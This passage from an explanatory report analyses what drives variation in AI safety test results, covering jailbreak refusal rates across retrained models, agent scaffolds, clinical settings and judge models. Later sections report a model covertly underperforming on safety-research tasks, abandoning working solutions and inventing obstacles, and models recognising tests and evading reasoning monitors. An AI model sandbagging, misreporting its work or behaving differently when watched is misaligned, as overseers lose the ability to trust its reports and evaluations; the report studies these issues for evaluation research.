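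A fault in the fitting or in the reading of its output is more likely. In the same check, the language models explain 18.73% of the variance. If the prompt variance were zero, all the differences between prompts would have stayed in the remainder, and this figure would have been close to 13.9%. It almost equals 13.9/(13.9 + 60.3), which is the model share when the total leaves out the prompts' variation. The software seems to have separated that variation from the remainder, and the calculation then dropped it. The estimate of about 20% is therefore more credible than zero.

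The researchers also analysed which responses were among the worst 5% for each language model. The prompt effects had a variance of 0.25 in log-odds, or a latent share of 0.25/(0.25 + 3.29), about 7%. This suggests that different models mostly fail worst on different prompts, though chance in single responses would produce the same pattern. The estimate also deserves some caution because it comes from a similar kind of fit to the one that went wrong.

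### Training the same model again

SHARP compares finished products, which may differ because of their training data, their safety training or the many random choices involved in training a model. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) separated some of these causes by training models repeatedly in a nested design (*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*).

Chang and colleagues started with a public collection of models that covers 25 *data recipes*, each a body of training text with its own sources and filters. For each recipe, the collection includes three *pretraining runs*, each a complete training of a 1-billion-parameter model from random starting weights. They gave every base model the same safety training twice, using two *post-training seeds*, random numbers that set the order of the training examples. This produced 25 × 3 × 2 = 150 models.

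Each model then gave 20 responses to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts, which are harmful requests worded to get around safety training. The outcome was the non-refusal rate, the share of coherent responses that a judge model did not label as refusals. The rate averaged 53%, but the judge missed many refusals, and correcting for this with human labels lowered the average to about 28%.

The researchers first divided the variance in the models' average rates, using the corrected figures.

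| Source of differences in the average rate | Variance share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Data recipe | 49% | 12% to 70% |
| Pretraining run within a recipe | 32% | 16% to 59% |
| Post-training seed within a run | 19% | 11% to 37% |

About half of the variance is therefore between models trained on the same data. Almost none of this half comes from chance variation in the responses, because each model's average is taken over roughly 64,000 of them. Chance moves the average by at most about 0.2 percentage points, while changing only the post-training seed moves it by about 2 points.

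The intervals are too wide to show that the recipe matters more than the run. Which of the two accounts for more variance also depends on the prompts and the judge. For benign prompts, the run accounted for 72% of the variance and the recipe for 12%. With a different judge model, the run also accounted for more of the variance on jailbreak prompts, at 49% compared with 23% for the recipe. Chang and colleagues rank the two only for benign prompts.

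These differences are large enough to mislead someone who compares training data. If a researcher trains one model on each of two recipes, the model with the lower non-refusal rate will come from the recipe with the higher six-model average in 23.4% of comparisons. A single model's rate typically differs from its recipe's average by 3.4 percentage points, about the same as the standard deviation between recipes. Averaging over three pretraining runs reduces this difference to 2.0 points.

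### How often a model fails and which prompts it fails on

Chang and colleagues also asked whether different models fail on the same prompts. For each pair of models, they calculated the correlation between the two models' non-refusal rates across the 3,212 prompts and corrected it for chance variation in the responses.

| What two models share | Average correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
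| Recipe and pretraining run | 0.984 | 0.982 to 0.985 |
| Recipe only | 0.811 | 0.804 to 0.817 |
| Neither | 0.779 | 0.766 to 0.788 |

The recipe matters much less here than the individual run. Moving to another run of the same recipe lowers the correlation by 0.173, and changing the recipe as well lowers it by only another 0.032. In all 25 recipes, the average correlation was higher within a run than between runs of the same recipe.

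The two analyses measure different terms of the crossed model. A model's average rate over all prompts reflects its main effect. The correlation ignores that average and compares only the pattern of high and low rates. It depends on the prompt main effect, which all the models share, and on the prompt × model interaction, which some of them share:

correlation = (prompt variance + shared interaction variance) / (prompt variance + all interaction variance)

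If rates vary about equally widely in every model, the three correlations divide the variation between prompts into four parts. Of that variation, 0.779 is common to all the models, 0.032 (0.811 − 0.779) is specific to the recipe, 0.173 (0.984 − 0.811) to the run, and the remaining 0.016 to the post-training seed. The right-hand column below is calculated from the published correlations.

| Source | Share of differences between models' average rates | Share of variation between prompts within a model |
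|---|---|---|
| Common to all models | – | 78% |
| Data recipe | 49% | 3% |
| Pretraining run | 32% | 17% |
| Post-training seed | 19% | 2% |

The run accounts for more than three quarters of the interaction but only a third of the variance in average rates, because prompt-specific effects largely cancel in an average. Given the spread of rates found for one of the recipes, the run-specific part of the rate on a single prompt has a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points. Averaged over 3,212 independent prompts, that would shrink to about a quarter of a point. Two runs can therefore have nearly the same overall rate and still fail on noticeably different prompts.

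In Chang and colleagues' study, 78% of the variation between prompts is common to all 150 models, so a prompt that often succeeds on one model is a good candidate for testing the others. When the researchers took the tenth of prompts on which one model failed most often, another run of the same recipe failed on them 93% as often, and a model from a different recipe 92% as often. They conclude that which jailbreaks work on a model depends far more on its pretraining run than on its data, but this is true only of the differences between models.

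Conclusions about individual prompts carry over less well from one model to another. Of the prompts that one model failed to refuse at least nine times in ten, a second model also failed at least that often on 75.0% if it came from the same run with a different post-training seed, 60.9% if it came from another run of the same recipe, and 58.7% if it came from another recipe. Rankings of prompt templates carry over even less well. In the part of the prompt set that combines 300 requests with 91 reusable templates, the same template was the most successful on both models in 67% of pairs from the same run, but in only 27% of pairs from different runs of one recipe.

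Chang and colleagues also used the templates to examine the interaction more closely. They estimated how effective each template was on each model and how readily the model refused each request, then subtracted both, leaving the effects specific to each pairing of template and request. For the 24 recipes other than the main one, these effects had an average correlation of only 0.42 between runs of the same recipe, but still about 0.95 between models from the same run. A tester who knows which templates and requests are risky for one run would therefore predict the riskiest combinations for another run quite poorly.

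The pattern is distinctive enough to identify a run. The researchers took the rates of a model with the second post-training seed and looked for the closest match among models from all 75 runs with the first seed. They found the correct run every time, and 98% of the time when they used only 50 randomly chosen prompts.

### Random seeds and repeated runs

Reusing the same random seed removes only a small part of this variation. Chang and colleagues repeated one pretraining run twice with its original seed, which fixed the starting weights and the order of the data. Models from different runs with the same seed had an average correlation of 0.844, compared with 0.814 for runs of this recipe with different seeds and 0.985 for models that share a run. Graphics processors can still add numbers in a slightly different order each time, and the resulting rounding differences grow during training.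 Anyone who wants to study the same failures therefore needs the trained weights, because the code, data and seed are not enough to reproduce them.

Later training adds further variation. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two open-weight models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on ordinary instructions and answers that included no safety-related questions. They ran each fine-tuning with five random seeds and tested the resulting models on 440 unsafe requests. In the most extreme case, the share of requests that the Llama model fulfilled ranged from 73% to 82% across seeds. Some of this range comes from random variation in the responses, since a single pass over 440 requests has a standard error of up to 2 percentage points.

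Fine-tuning increased the harmfulness score substantially for both models and both datasets, so the seed did not change that conclusion. But the seed could easily change which of two methods of limiting the damage looks better if each lowers the rate by a few points and the researcher fine-tunes only one model with each.

### How far results from small models reach

Chang and colleagues report correlations and shares only for models with at most 1 billion parameters. They also tested models with 150 million and 300 million parameters on one recipe. The correlation for a shared run exceeded that for a shared recipe by 0.204 in the smallest models, 0.211 in the middle size and 0.171 in the largest.

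This does not show that the run matters less as models grow. The smallest models failed to refuse 78% of the time, which left less room for differences between prompts. When the researchers counted only responses that the judge labelled harmful, rather than all non-refusals, the order of the smallest and largest models reversed, with gaps of 0.064 and 0.165. Three small model sizes with such different refusal rates are a poor basis for extrapolation.

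The models are also unusually alike, since they share an architecture and the same safety training. A separately trained model of the same size, OLMo 2 1B, had an average correlation of 0.64 with the 150 models, compared with 0.78 between models from different recipes within the collection. The share of variation common to all models would probably be lower still among products from competing developers.

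The safety data seems less important to the result. Chang and colleagues replaced it for the main recipe and found almost the same gap between a shared run and a shared recipe, 0.178 instead of 0.175. But they left out OLMo 2's final stage of reinforcement learning, and commercial models receive much more safety training. More training could make separate runs converge on the same refusals. It could also remove the failures that all runs have in common and leave mostly the unusual ones, so the run would account for a larger share of what remains.

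An experiment with large models could distinguish these possibilities, but would need several complete pretraining runs of each recipe. Chang and colleagues cite an earlier project in which each of ten runs of a 7-billion-parameter model took about 15,000 GPU-hours. Until someone runs such an experiment on models with modern safety training, the 17% share for the pretraining run should not be applied to commercial systems.

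Developers normally release only one training run of a given recipe, so comparing products cannot separate the effect of the recipe from chance differences between runs. SHARP's model component of 15% includes both, along with differences in architecture and safety training. A researcher who wants to credit a safer result to better data needs to separate these effects, but a buyer who is only choosing among existing products does not.

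### Wording and outcomes other than harm

SHARP used one wording for each prompt, so its prompt component includes differences that rewording might have removed. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of wording, but on correctness rather than harm. It changed benchmark questions in ways that kept the right answer the same, such as adding typos or spaces or paraphrasing. It then divided the variance in each model's correctness into a part between questions and a part between versions of the same question.

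Wording accounted for about half of the variance in most of the open-weight models. In the two commercial models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, the total variance was smaller, and wording accounted for more than about 25% of it. These shares are upper limits for the effect of wording itself, because the researchers collected only one response per version.

The measured shares also depend on which changes the researchers chose. On average across six benchmarks, the most damaging word-level change lowered accuracy by 6 to 9 percentage points, depending on the model. The most damaging paraphrase lowered it by less than 1.2 points for every model except GPT-5, which lost 5.7. A test with paraphrases alone would probably have found a much smaller wording share. The shares also vary by benchmark. Wording accounted for more than half of the variance on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, while differences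 between questions dominated on four other benchmarks.

The effect of wording also depends on the model, since a single type of change altered the ranking of six open-weight models in 63% of cases. Wording could matter more or less for harmful outputs than it did in these tests, but its effect is unlikely to be negligible, because Angell and colleagues found that rewordings can change harmful-output rates by orders of magnitude.

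A study of creative tasks shows that the shares can change greatly depending on what is measured, even when the prompts, models and responses stay the same. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models for unusual uses of a plastic bottle. They worded the request in ten ways, from a plain instruction to one that gave the model a creative persona, and collected 100 responses to each wording from every model. They measured the number of ideas in each response and the ideas' average originality, neither of which measures harm.

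| Source | Originality | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 36% | 4% |
| Model | 41% | 51% |
| Prompt × model | 12% | 11% |
| Chance between responses | 11% | 34% |

The prompt strongly affected how original the ideas were but hardly affected how many there were. Prompts could have similarly uneven effects in safety tests, for example on how likely a model is to give a harmful response and how severe that response is. A tester who reports that prompts explain a certain share of "harm" therefore needs to state which of these the judge measured.

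Haase and colleagues report very narrow intervals, such as 35.8% to 37.1% for the effect of prompts on originality. These intervals treat the ten prompts and twelve models as fixed. When the result is generalized to other prompts, the chi-squared method gives an interval of about 21% to 66%, even if the other components are known exactly.

### Why the percentages cannot be averaged

The four studies that divide variance into shares do not divide the same total, as the following table shows.

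| Study | Outcome | Variation that the shares divide | Where chance in responses goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abhishek and colleagues | Severity of social harm | Single responses from 11 models to 901 prompts | Into the remainder, with the interaction |
| Chang and colleagues | Non-refusal rate | Average rates of 150 related models | Almost entirely averaged out |
| Romanou and colleagues | Correct answers | One model's answers to reworded questions | Into the wording share |
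| Haase and colleagues | Originality or number of ideas | Single responses from 12 models to 10 versions of one request | Into a separate component |

Averaging SHARP's 15% for models with the creative study's 41% would not give the share for any one population of prompts or models, or for any single outcome. The 49% for data recipes is even less comparable, because it is a share of the differences between models' average rates, and those differences exclude the main effect of prompts.

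The studies agree that main effects alone give an incomplete picture. All three that can detect an interaction between models and prompts or wordings found one. SHARP's design cannot isolate such an interaction, but the large share of variation it leaves unexplained could include one.

The two studies of harm can also be compared on roughly the same basis. For one recipe, Chang and colleagues publish the average non-refusal rate and the variance of the rates across prompts. Combined with the correlations and the spread of the models' averages, these figures can be used to estimate how the variance in single responses divides. Prompts account for about 36%, models for 1%, their interaction for 10% and chance for 53%. The paper does not include this calculation, which uses the judge's uncorrected labels.

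Prompts account for more of the variation than models do in both studies, although SHARP's margin is well within its uncertainty. The model share is 1% among the 150 related models and 15% in SHARP. The studies measured different outcomes, but the choice of models probably explains most of the gap. Chang and colleagues compared models with the same architecture and safety training, whereas SHARP's eleven models came from seven developers with their own methods and standards for what a model should refuse.

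## Deployment settings: small average effects and large interactions

The studies that compare prompts with model versions kept the deployment setting fixed, so they can't show whether a result from plain chat holds when the same model works inside an agent. Gringras tested this in a study first posted in March 2026 and revised that October, which put the same questions to six models directly and through three scaffolds. The scaffold accounted for only 0.5% of the variance in safety scores, but for one model on one benchmark, the share of safe answers differed by 47.5 percentage points between scaffolds.

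### Three scaffolds and a direct call

The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, Mistral Large 2 and DeepSeek V3.2, in the versions available in February 2026. They answered 2,617 prompts from four benchmarks, each with its own definition of a safe answer.

| Benchmark | Prompts | Safe answer | Safe with direct calls |
|---|---|---|---|
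| BBQ (social bias) | 800 | The one the passage supports, or "unknown" if it supports none | 90.8% |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | The true one, rather than a common misconception | 83.5% |
| XSTest and OR-Bench | 500 | A refusal if the request is unsafe, help if it only looks unsafe | 74.5% |
| Sycophancy | 500 | One that does not simply match the user's stated views | 33.8% |

Many of the "unsafe" answers are wrong but not harmful, so these rates are only loosely related to harmful-output rates. Gringras analysed 60,112 of the 62,808 responses that a complete test would have produced, and excluded the rest mostly because an older Gemini model had answered the sycophancy questions.

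In a direct call, the model receives the benchmark's instructions and the question once. The *ReAct* scaffold lets the model alternate between reasoning and using tools for up to five rounds. The only tools are a calculator, a scratchpad and a search of the prompt, and the model used a tool in about a quarter of responses. In the *multi-agent* scaffold, a second copy of the model checks the first copy's answer for unsafe, biased, sycophantic or false content, and the first copy can then revise its answer once.

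In the *map-reduce* scaffold, the model breaks the question into sub-questions. Separate calls to the same model, known as workers, each answer one sub-question without seeing the original question. A final call receives the original question and the workers' answers, then chooses a response.

Three of the four benchmarks are multiple-choice, and map-reduce usually drops the answer options when it splits a question. Gringras recorded the text that passed between calls in 150 map-reduce runs. Answer-option markers, such as "(A)", appeared in 75 of the 150 original questions but in only 8 of the 423 inputs to workers. The workers were therefore usually answering an open question, and the final call had to match their answers to options the workers had not received.

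To see how much this mattered, Gringras gave the options back to the workers on 200 questions from BBQ and TruthfulQA, using five models. Out of 1,000 responses, 854 were safe with direct calls, 681 with map-reduce, and 784 with map-reduce and the options restored. Restoring the options recovered about 60% of the loss overall, but 91% for Opus 4.6 and nothing for Llama 4. Gringras also told the workers to consider the options, which may have contributed to the recovery. Longer reasoning does not seem to cause the loss. On a similar set of questions, asking models to reason step by step without splitting the task changed their scores by −0.4 to +5.5 points.

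### Why a 7.3-point drop is a 0.5% share

Across all four benchmarks, 75.9% of responses were safe with direct calls, 75.1% with ReAct, 75.0% with the multi-agent scaffold and 68.6% with map-reduce. The 7.3-point drop from direct calls to map-reduce (95% interval 6.4 to 8.1) means about one more unsafe answer for every 14 questions. Gringras divided the variance in single responses as follows.

| Source | Variance share |
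|---|---|
| Benchmark | 15.1% |
| Model × benchmark | 1.9% |
| Model | 1.5% |
| Scaffold × benchmark | 1.5% |
| Scaffold | 0.5% |
| Model × scaffold | 0.5% |
| Remainder | 77.6% |

The scaffold share can be calculated almost directly from the four average rates. Their mean is about 73.7%, and their variance is 8.6 squared percentage points. Yes-or-no labels with that mean have a total variance of about 1,940 squared points, so the scaffold share is 0.44%. A scaffold would have to lower the rate by a very large amount to produce a large share. If three of the settings had equal rates of about 75%, the fourth would have to be more than 40 points lower for the scaffold share to match the benchmark's 15.1%.

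The shares add up to only 98.6% because of the missing Gemini responses. Gemini's average looks high partly because it excludes the sycophancy questions, on which the other models scored lowest. That part of the variation could be due to either the model or the benchmark, and the method Gringras used assigns it to neither.

The table has no row for individual prompts. Each prompt belongs to one benchmark, so the benchmark share covers only the differences between four groups of prompts. Differences between prompts within a benchmark fall in the remainder, along with chance and every interaction that involves a particular prompt. The total prompt share is probably much larger than 15.1%. Some of the remainder also involves the scaffold. On three of the benchmarks and a control set of factual questions, 14.8% of responses through a scaffold had a different label from the direct response to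 the same prompt. Each cell has only one response, so it is unknown how many of those labels would have changed if the same prompt had been run again in the same setting.

Gringras emphasises that the benchmark explains 33 times as much variance as the scaffold. This ratio depends heavily on the choice of benchmarks, because the sycophancy scores are much lower than the rest. Based on the published rates, removing the sycophancy questions would reduce the benchmark's share of the variance to about 1.5% and raise the scaffold's share to about 0.8%, which would lower the ratio to roughly 2.

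### Scaffold effects that cancel

Each scaffold's average combines gains on some benchmarks with losses on others. The next table shows the percentage-point change from a direct call, for prompts with a valid response in both settings.

| Benchmark | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | −0.2 | −7.6 | −8.3 |
| TruthfulQA | +0.6 | +4.1 | −19.3 |
| XSTest and OR-Bench | −5.2 | −0.5 | +6.7 |
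| Sycophancy | +0.3 | +2.1 | +0.2 |

Gringras decided in advance to treat an average change of less than 2 points as negligible, and the multi-agent scaffold's average change of −0.8 points falls within that limit. But the scaffold lowered the BBQ score by 7.6 points and raised the TruthfulQA score by 4.1. The BBQ loss mainly reflects excessive caution. When the passage gave enough information to answer, accuracy fell from 84.9% to 67.9%, and when it did not, accuracy rose slightly. The critic seems to have pushed models towards answering "unknown" even when the passage contained the answer.

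The average gain of 6.7 points for map-reduce on XSTest and OR-Bench is also misleading. GPT-5.2 improved because it refused fewer harmless requests (37.1%, down from 57.1%). But Llama 4 refused only 83.2% of unsafe requests through map-reduce, compared with 94.4% when called directly, so the share it failed to refuse tripled from 5.6% to 16.8%. The average doesn't show this increase, which matters more than GPT-5.2's improvement to a developer worried about harmful outputs.

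Differences between models can cancel in the same way. The clearest case is the effect of map-reduce on sycophancy. The rates below are the shares of answers that were not sycophantic.

| | Direct | Map-reduce | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 32.2% | −16.8 |
| Llama 4 | 11.0% | 29.8% | +18.8 |
| Average | 30.0% | 31.0% | +1.0 |

The average effect for these two models is +1.0 points. The effect for Opus 4.6 is 17.8 points below that average and the effect for Llama 4 is 17.8 points above it, so the model-specific part is almost 18 times as large as the shared part. Of the variance in the four rates, 56% is between the models, 44% is interaction and 0.1% is due to the scaffold. The choice of model also matters much less with map-reduce, where Opus 4.6 leads by 2.4 points, than with direct calls, where it leads by 38.

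The other three models changed by between −4.2 and +3.3 points. Across all five, the average change is about half a point, and the standard deviation between models is 13 points. A developer who used the average to predict the effect on a new model could easily be wrong about its direction.

Gringras suggests one reason for the opposite effects. The sycophancy questions begin with a description of the user, and the model sometimes copies the user's politics, values or opinions into the sub-questions. Opus 4.6 did this for 50.4% of questions and Llama 4 for 25.8%. Answers were sycophantic 74.6% of the time when the sub-questions included such details and 60.3% when they did not. But DeepSeek V3.2 copied them most often, at 58.0%, and its score fell by only 4.2 points. The final call also always includes the full description, so the copied details cannot be the only source of sycophancy. Llama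 4 started near the bottom of the scale and had little room to fall, which may explain part of the pattern.

A reversal confined to one benchmark is mostly part of the three-way interaction of model, scaffold and benchmark, which the variance table includes in the remainder. Gringras reports that this interaction accounts for about 0.8% of the variance when separated out. All the terms involving the scaffold then account for 3.3%, less than a sixth of which comes from the main effect. That 3.3% corresponds to a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points, so for a given model and benchmark, a typical scaffold moves the safe rate about that far from the pair's average. The main effect alone would suggest about 3 points.

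The largest range was 47.5 points, for DeepSeek V3.2 on TruthfulQA, where map-reduce lowered the score by 37.8 points and the multi-agent scaffold raised it by 9.7. For Llama 4, the scaffold explains only 0.1% of the variance in all its responses, but its rates under the best and worst scaffold on each benchmark still differ by an average of 13.6 points.

### Ranking models by one safety score

Interactions this large make it risky to rank models by a single average. For the five models with complete data, Gringras calculated a generalizability coefficient (G) of 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0.000 to 0.879. G is the share of variance in the models' average scores that reflects stable differences between them.

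The models' underlying safety levels have an estimated standard deviation of only 2.6 percentage points. The main source of error is the model × benchmark interaction, which has a standard deviation of up to 9 points. Gringras projects that G would rise to 0.51 with 8 scaffolds and 12 benchmarks. Most of the improvement would come from the extra benchmarks, because averaging over three times as many cuts the error variance from this interaction to a third.

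The projection is no more certain than the components behind it, which were estimated from five models. Dropping the sycophancy benchmark raises G to 0.58, and a method that can include Gemini gives 0.37. The interval still starts at zero in both cases. Gringras concludes that a single composite score is not a sound basis for deciding whether to release a model. The evidence supports this conclusion, but it does not show that the models are equally safe or that no composite could work.

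### Answer formats and the wording inside a scaffold

Because map-reduce turns multiple-choice questions into open ones, Gringras also measured the effect of that change without the splitting. Five models answered 220 questions in both formats. The open format raised the safe rate by 4.8 points on BBQ, 5.7 on TruthfulQA and 19.6 on sycophancy, but lowered the score on the knowledge test MMLU by 9.2 points. These gaps, which Gringras summarises as roughly 5 to 20 points, are larger than the average effect of ReAct or the multi-agent scaffold.

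The format also changed which model looked best. On the sycophancy questions, GPT-5.2 led Opus 4.6 by 57.1% to 42.1% with multiple choice, but Opus 4.6 led by 75.0% to 60.0% with open answers. A program extracted the multiple-choice answers and compared them with a key, while a judge model scored the open ones, so the gaps may come partly from the scoring. They don't show that a model is safer in one format than in the other.

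Some of the variation that the variance table attributes to the scaffold is an effect of rewording the prompt. In the table, "prompt" means the text the tester supplied, which was the same for every scaffold, but the workers in map-reduce received a different text.

The instructions inside a scaffold can matter more than its structure. In a further experiment, Gringras ran chains of four calls that differed only in how strongly they told the model to look for a problem. With minimal instructions, BBQ accuracy changed by less than 4 points for every model. With aggressive instructions to look for bias, it fell in all six models, by 2.3 points for Opus 4.6 and 22.0 for Mistral Large 2. Similar instructions to look for misconceptions raised TruthfulQA scores in all six, by as much as 18.7 points (Llama 4).

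Scaffolds that share a label such as "map-reduce" can have very different effects. On 50 BBQ questions with DeepSeek V3.2, Gringras's map-reduce scaffold lowered accuracy by 28 points. A version built with LangChain, a widely used toolkit for agents, lowered it by only 4, and its workers could see the original question. The main study tested three simple scaffolds with no web access, memory or external documents, so the 0.5% share describes those three rather than scaffolds in general. The benchmarks are also proxies that cover bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and refusals. Gringras did not test deception by the model or help with weapons or cyberattacks, where scaffolds might have larger or smaller effects.

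### A clinical study in which the setting explains 45%

In radiology, a different study gives the setting a far larger share. Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, put 200 multiple-choice questions to 34 open-weight models in six settings. The settings differed in the information that came with each question:

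| Setting | Accuracy | High-risk errors | Dangerous overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 73.5% | 12.0% | 8.0% |
| Correct explanation by a radiologist | 94.1% | 2.6% | 1.6% |
| The same, plus one distracting sentence | 92.5% | 3.5% | 2.3% |
| Text retrieved from a radiology website | 76.0% | 9.6% | 5.7% |
| Report by a multi-step retrieval agent | 78.1% | 10.3% | 8.0% |
| As much retrieved text as the model can take | 74.0% | 10.6% | 6.0% |

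A high-risk error is a wrong answer that could plausibly lead to meaningful harm if a doctor acted on it. Dangerous overconfidence means that the model consistently gives the same wrong and clinically risky answer when asked a question repeatedly.

The researchers divided the variance in each measure among the setting, the model's family (such as Llama or Qwen) and their interaction. The remainder in the next table was calculated by subtraction. The last column is a new estimate, based on the averages above, of the upper limit for the setting's share when the two settings with a radiologist's explanation are left out.

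| Measure | Setting | Family | Interaction | Remainder | Setting, without the explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk errors | 45% | 8% | 4% | 43% | 5% |
| Dangerous overconfidence | 38% | 17% | 8% | 37% | 10% |
| Accuracy | 43% | 9% | 6% | 42% | 3% |

Wind and colleagues conclude that safety in this test depended more on the deployment than on the model. But the setting's large share of the variation comes almost entirely from the radiologist's explanations, which were written by someone who knew the correct answer. Wind and colleagues treat these explanations as an upper limit on what good evidence could achieve, not as something a hospital could deploy. The choice among the four realistic settings explains little of the variation.

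The comparison with model families also understates how much models differ, because differences between members of one family are counted in the remainder. The families include models of very different sizes, from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters across the whole study. For high-risk errors, family and remainder together account for 51%, and the setting for 45%. But the remainder also includes how each model reacts to the settings, so it isn't possible to tell from these figures whether the setting or the model version matters more.

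The small interaction shares make sense for settings that supply the answer, since the explanations made all 34 models more accurate and reduced their high-risk errors. Retrieval affected the models less uniformly. Dangerous overconfidence averaged 8.0% both with the question alone and with the retrieval agent's report, but the report lowered the rate for 14 models and raised it for 18.

The gap between 45% here and 0.5% in Gringras's study is mostly a matter of what each analysis divides. Wind and colleagues first averaged each model's results over all 200 questions, which removes the differences between questions and most of the chance variation. Gringras divided the variance in single responses. The published averages allow a rough conversion in both directions:

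| Study and factor | Share for single responses | Share for rates averaged over prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Gringras: scaffold | 0.5% | about 29% |
| Wind and colleagues: setting, for high-risk errors | about 2% | 45% |

The 29% applies to the five models with complete data. Differences among those models account for another 53% of the variation, and the interaction accounts for 18%. On a common basis, the importance of settings in medicine and elsewhere differs by a factor of less than two for averaged rates and about four for single responses. The two published figures differ by a factor of 90 because they are not on a common basis.

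Averaging also hides how unevenly the errors are spread across questions. When the models saw only the question, 15 of the 200 questions produced 46% of all high-risk errors, and 33 of the 34 models made such an error on one of them. The rates for those 15 questions imply that differences between questions account for more than a quarter of the variance in single responses in that setting. The analysis of averaged rates has no term for these differences. It also treats one radiologist's labels as correct, although a second radiologist agreed with the high-risk labels on only 59.8% of the answer options.

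### An interaction that appeared with a new version

A setting can affect one version of a model and have almost no effect on another. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI compared its models' performance on matched coding tasks described either as safety research or as research to make AI more capable. GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the graded items when the work was described as safety research and about 16% when it was described as capabilities research. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol performed almost equally well under both descriptions.

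The outcome here is unfinished work rather than harmful text, but the model did not disclose that it was doing less. Staff had also seen it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. The drop coincided with signs of ethical doubts about the tasks, and OpenAI thinks an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of them, such as teaching models to evade monitoring. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause.

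In the crossed model, this is a version × setting interaction. The description lowers completion by 6 points for one version and by about 0 for the other, so the average effect is −3 points and each version differs from it by 3 points. GPT-6 Astra completed over a third fewer items when the work was called safety research, but if half of its tasks carried each description, the description would explain only 0.8% of the variance in whether it completed an item.

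A developer who had tested GPT-5.6 Sol with both descriptions could reasonably have dropped one of them from later tests, which would have hidden the problem in GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's monitors also mostly missed the behaviour, so comparing the two descriptions was an important source of evidence.

### When the model recognises the test

Unlike most real settings, every laboratory setting is a test. If a model behaves differently when it recognises that it is being tested, adding more scaffolds and system prompts to the test will not make the results representative. The effect of being in a test, like that of any factor the tester never varies, becomes part of the overall mean and of the other components.

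Recent models show signs of such recognition. The news site Transformer reports that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning mentioned being evaluated much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's did. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator with early access, concluded that this made its tests less useful. The system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, the developer's account of its safety tests, describes further signs, according to excerpts in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026).

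Recognition only distorts the results if it changes what the model does. Suppose that a model recognises a share r of test prompts, and that its harmful-output rate is a when it recognises a test and b when it does not. Then

measured rate = r × a + (1 − r) × b

With a = 0.1% and b = 2%, a model that recognises half of the test prompts has a measured rate of 1.05%. A newer version that recognises 90% of them has a measured rate of 0.29%, even if a and b are unchanged. If neither version mistakes real use for a test, both produce harmful outputs 2% of the time in practice, although the newer one looks more than three times as safe in testing. Using more prompts and responses would make the measured rates more precise but would not correct this error.

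This affects comparisons between versions. OpenAI reports that, in safety tests, GPT-6 Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. The improvement may be real, or some of it may come from the higher rate of recognition. The two averages alone are not enough to tell which.

Testers could try to estimate a and b by comparing responses in which the model mentions a test with those in which it does not. However, prompts that look like tests may differ in other ways, such as being more blatantly harmful, so the comparison mixes the effect of recognition with that of the prompt. A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it. Transformer notes that GPT-6 Astra puts less of its thinking into words than earlier models, so it may recognise tests more often than measured. OpenAI found that models of this class could evade monitors that read their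 reasoning, mostly in tests that instructed them to do so.

Replaying real users' requests through the real service would remove many of the cues that identify a test, but the tester would still need evidence that the model responds to the replayed requests as it did to the originals. If a model often recognises tests, the share of variance attributed to deployment settings describes those settings under laboratory conditions, and only data from actual use can show whether it also applies there.

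## The judge as a source of variation

People in the British survey ticked their own answers to the twelve questions, but a judge must label a model's response before it counts towards a harmful-output rate. Another judge might have chosen a different label. If several judges label the same responses, the judge becomes another crossed factor, alongside prompts, model versions and deployment settings.

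### How judges enter the variance

In this section, an *item* is one model's response to one prompt. *Judge severity* is the difference between a judge's average label and the average across all judges. *Judge × item disagreement* is disagreement over particular responses. Two judges may flag the same number of responses overall, even though one flags a vague answer about picking locks and the other flags a villain's speech in a story. *Judge × model bias* occurs when a judge tends to label one model's responses more harshly or leniently than other judges do, for example because those responses resemble the judge's own writing.

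Suppose that K judges each label all n items from a model. They add this much to the variance of the model's measured rate:

V(severity)/K + V(judge × model)/K + V(judge × item)/(nK)

The last term also includes any inconsistency when a judge labels the same item twice. If the same judges label a second model's responses, severity cancels in the comparison, so the variance that judges add to the difference is

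2 × [V(judge × model)/K + V(judge × item)/(nK)]

| Component | Distorts one model's rate | Distorts a comparison by the same judges | Shrinks with more items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | Yes | No | No |
| Judge × item | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge × model | Yes | Yes | No |

Suppose the three standard deviations are 4, 20 and 3 percentage points, in the order of the table. With one judge and 400 items per model, judges add a standard error of 4.5 points to the difference between two models. Using 4,000 items only reduces this to 4.3 points, because nearly all of it comes from judge × model bias. If a different judge labelled each model's responses, severity would no longer cancel, and the standard error with 400 items would be 7.2 points.

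*CyclicJudge* shows that judge effects can be large, although it measures the quality of conversations rather than harm. Five judge models scored responses to 80 questions from 1 to 10. For GPT-5.2's responses, differences between judges made up 21% of the variance in single scores, but over 95% of the variance in the average score from one randomly chosen judge across 80 responses. Because the analysis treats each model separately, these differences combine the judges' severity with judge × model bias.

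The choice of judge changed which model ranked higher. When Qwen 2.5 7B was the judge, its own responses averaged 8.02 and GPT-5.2's averaged 7.91. When GPT-5.2 was the judge, its own responses averaged 8.67 and Qwen's averaged 6.10. A difference in the judges' severity alone could not have reversed the ranking. Both judges may favour their own responses, or GPT-5.2 may notice faults that the much weaker Qwen misses. The scores are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

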